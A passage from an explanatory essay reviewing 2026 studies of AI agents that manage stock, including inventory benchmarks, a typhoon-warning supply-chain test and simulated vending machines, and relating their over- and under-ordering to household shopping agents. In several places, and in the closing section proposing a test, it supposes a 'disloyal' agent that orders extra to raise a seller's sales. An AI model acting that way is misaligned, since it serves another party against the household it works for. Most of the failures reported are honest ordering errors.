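Newer models have the same trouble with holding cost. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models with a standard formula that calculates a target stock level from past demand. The comparison uses 1,320 restocking problems, nearly half of them created from the sales records of the clothing chain H&M. The table shows how often Gemini 3 Flash and the formula had stock left over at the end of a period.

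| Cost of keeping a unit for one period, per $1 of profit on a sale | Formula | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 47.0% | 73.6% |
| $0.25 | 52.7% | 75.2% |
| $0.05 | 59.7% | 76.4% |

When keeping a unit costs as much as a sale earns, a good buyer accepts frequent stockouts, but Gemini kept almost as much spare stock as when storage was nearly free. A household agent that behaved this way would keep almost as much spare yoghurt as spare detergent, even though no seller gained from it. Overstocking therefore doesn't prove that an agent is disloyal.

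Gemini still earned more than the formula overall. It scored 0.494 and the formula 0.445, where the score is profit as a share of the most anyone could have earned with perfect foresight and no leftover stock. Gemini did much better than the formula when a quarter of orders never arrived, because it could work out that a shipment was lost. When demand was steady, the formula scored 0.802 and Gemini 0.653, partly because Gemini mistook random variation for trends. Most families use detergent fairly steadily, so a simple re-order rule may serve them better than a model that decides every order.

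The best automatic method showed Gemini the formula's answer and let it make changes, and it scored 0.538. The researchers then gave 69 people in a classroom three of the problems, each with a different division of work between person and software. When participants saw both the formula's and the model's recommendations and then decided for themselves, they scored 0.534. The model scored 0.482 when it decided alone on the same problems.

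When participants could only send Gemini written advice every four periods, they scored 0.464. In the earlier field experiment at the spare-parts chain, merchants did well by adjusting the forecast that fed the ordering software. The results may differ because the software used the merchants' numbers exactly, while Gemini had to interpret free-form advice. If so, a household should tell its agent how many extra pots of yoghurt it expects to eat, not just that guests are coming.

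### Right about the problem, wrong about the order

A model can order too much even when it understands the situation. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four models manage an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Each week the model read imperfect reports on sales, freight prices, port delays and suppliers, wrote down what it believed was happening and placed an order. Holding a unit in stock cost $1 a week, and each unit of unmet demand cost $20.

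Each model's score measures its total cost against two benchmarks. A simple rule that restocks to a fixed level and ignores the reports scores 0. A statistical program that reads the same reports and calculates the probability of each problem scores 1, although it has the advantage of knowing how the simulated world works. If the total cost is $9,101 with the rule, $6,932 with the program and $8,539 with a model, the model has saved $562 of a possible $2,169 and scores 0.26.

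| Model | Hidden problems it noticed | Average score | Scenarios in which it beat the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

All four models noticed most problems, usually within a week, but their orders differed greatly. In one run, Claude identified a blocked port, then stopped ordering because 104 units were on the way, even though they were stuck behind that port. It was out of stock for four weeks. DeepSeek responded to a two-week canal closure by ordering 80 units when 117 were already on the way and customers were buying about 20 a week. Since each model ran each scenario only once, the averages are more reliable than any single run.

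An agent that explains its orders well may therefore still order badly, so a household that judges it by its explanations could be misled. Agents also err by ordering both too much and too little, whereas a seller's agent usually gains only from sending more.

*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, November 2026) tested newer models on a supply chain of four firms, from an overseas factory to a shop. Each firm had its own ordering agent, which ran on the same model as the others but could not see their stock. Shoppers bought four units a day on average. A warning gave a 50 percent chance that a typhoon would close the port for three days, then raised it to 70 percent or lowered it to 30 percent as the storm approached.

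A three-day closure would cut off about 12 units, so the importer could simply add 0.5 × 12, or 6, units to its target stock. Even that was slightly too many, and adding 3 worked best. The table shows how many extra units the four firms together ordered over the five days of warnings when the risk ended at 70 percent, and how the warnings changed the average cost across all outcomes. All the models placed most of these extra orders while the risk was still 50 percent. The simple rule cost about 593 in normal weather.

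| Who ordered | Cost in normal weather, compared with the simple rule | Extra units ordered over the five days of warnings | Change in average cost from having warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule with the 6-unit response | Same | 14.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +4% | 12.5 | +17.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | +16% | 25.7 | +26.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +44% | 46.8 | +61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +77% | 33.1 | +169.4 |

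The warnings raised costs for all four models, but the increase was statistically significant only for the two Claude models. The Claude models also kept too much stock in normal weather. The experiment covered only ten patterns of demand, and the researchers set the models to low reasoning effort, so the models might do better at a higher setting.

Part of the excess came from four agents each adding a reserve. The shop's agent is the most similar to one that buys for a household. It ordered 5.8 extra units when run on Opus, 5.2 on Sonnet, 3.2 on Sol and 0.6 on Terra, which is at most about a day and a half of sales. A family whose agent read about a possible delivery strike might end up with only a few spare items.

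A shop could still exploit such caution by warning of shortages. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, labels such as "Only 3 remaining" did not make the agent more likely to choose a product, but the test did not measure how many units it bought.

### Simulated vending machines

The vending-machine tests require AI models to choose products, set prices and restock over a long period. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the original test from the company Andon Labs, had models run one simulated machine. A model's score was its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold goods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on average, but even the best models sometimes failed to sell a single item. Andon Labs has since extended the test to a simulated year and added a version in which several agents compete.

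Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, gave newer models a harder task: running 20 machines from a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days. They based demand on a real vending company's sales records. Each agent started with 40,000 yuan, and every restocking visit cost 35 yuan per machine. The table compares the agents' average results over three runs with those of a rule that calculates stock targets from 30 days of sales and restocks weekly.

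| Who ran the machines | Final assets, in thousands of yuan |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 |
| Rule-based program | 211 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 |

GPT-6.1 Sol beat the rule in all three runs, so a current model can manage stock better than a simple program. Computing cost about $240 per run, which is worthwhile for 20 machines. A household hoping to save a few dollars on detergent would need something much cheaper.

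The other models failed in different ways. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted almost nothing, but its machines stood empty a quarter of the time, often while the right goods were in the warehouse. In one run, Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times in about a month, including products that had stopped selling. It ordered 80 more units of one of them when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse. A subscription that keeps delivering after a teenager has left home has the same fault, but Kimi had access to its stock levels.

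Both vending tests value unsold goods at their purchase cost, although Shi and colleagues also charge for storage and write off expired products. A model that ends the test with a full warehouse therefore loses little. A family can't sell extra detergent back at the wholesale price, so the same orders would be worse for a household.

### Measuring disloyalty in a real home

None of these experiments measured how many extra bottles a disloyal agent would order. The sponsor experiments were about which product people chose, and in the ordering experiments the agent always worked for the firm whose stock it managed. A direct test would give one model the same household's records twice, once with instructions to serve the household and once with instructions to raise a shop's sales. The difference between the two sets of orders would measure disloyalty. Comparing the loyal agent's orders with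 the best possible orders would measure error.

Simulations also give agents better information than a household would. Gemini 3 Flash could see its exact stock and unmet demand. Even a small shop, such as the one Claude ran in Anthropic's Project Vend, has sales data, but a household usually has no record of what it uses.

A field trial would have to track an agent for months as it restocks real homes, and count what is in the cupboards and what people throw away. It would also need a comparison group of families that order for themselves, because people may use more when they have more. Without that group, a family that used 20 bottles, but would have used 12 if it had ordered for itself, would appear to have needed all 20.
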